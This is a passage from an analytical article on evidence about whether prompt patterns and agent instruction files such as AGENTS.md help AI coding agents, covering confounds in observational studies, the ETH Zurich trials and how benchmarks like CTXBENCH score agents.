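This doesn't show that the patterns have no effect, because developers chose their prompts to suit their tasks. Suppose that examples halve the number of issues, and that a plain request produces 0.4 issues on an easy task and 0.8 on a hard one. If developers use plain requests for easy tasks and add examples for hard ones, both groups average 0.4 issues, and the analysis finds no difference. Only an experiment that tries several prompts on the same task can separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the task's difficulty.

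The categories are also too broad to test the parts of a template that matter most. A plain request counts as the same pattern whether it is one vague sentence or a full specification with a signature. The analysis excluded 755 files that SonarQube could not process, and it did not test whether the remaining code worked.

### Wrong content, or no need for the files?

Dhuri argues that the ETH Zurich trial tested the wrong kind of text. Most instruction files describe process and style, but Dhuri contends that agents would benefit from requirements that the finished code must meet. Dhuri's preamble contained such requirements and removed most of the targeted defects, but the test was single-turn and did not use an agent. Dhuri also wrote the book that introduced the preamble.

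In the trials, agents followed the files' instructions about tools, so they would probably follow a rule about using decimals for money. Interface notes and fuller task descriptions also raised success rates, but each was written for one task, and an instruction file has to work for tasks its writer hasn't seen.

The other explanation is that agents no longer need the files because they can find the same information themselves. The experiment that deleted the documentation supports this directly. Anthropic also removed most of Claude Code's system prompt without measurable loss on its coding evaluations, which is consistent with this explanation. So is the ETH Zurich trial, where the weakest model gained the most from developer-written files, solving 11 more tasks, while Claude Code solved four fewer, although differences of that size could be chance.

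The two explanations are compatible because they concern different text. Agents don't need a description of the folders, but they can't look up a decision that nobody has written down. The trials could not show much benefit from recorded decisions, because they scored agents mainly on whether the code passed tests. The new tests in CTXBENCH deliberately accept any program that fits the task description, so an agent that ignores a project's rule on logging or error messages can still pass.

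Putting Dhuri's rules in an agent's AGENTS.md would test the first explanation, if the scoring covered both the rules and the program's behaviour. The file would probably help most in new projects with little code, because in an established payment system the agent can copy the decimal arithmetic from neighbouring functions.
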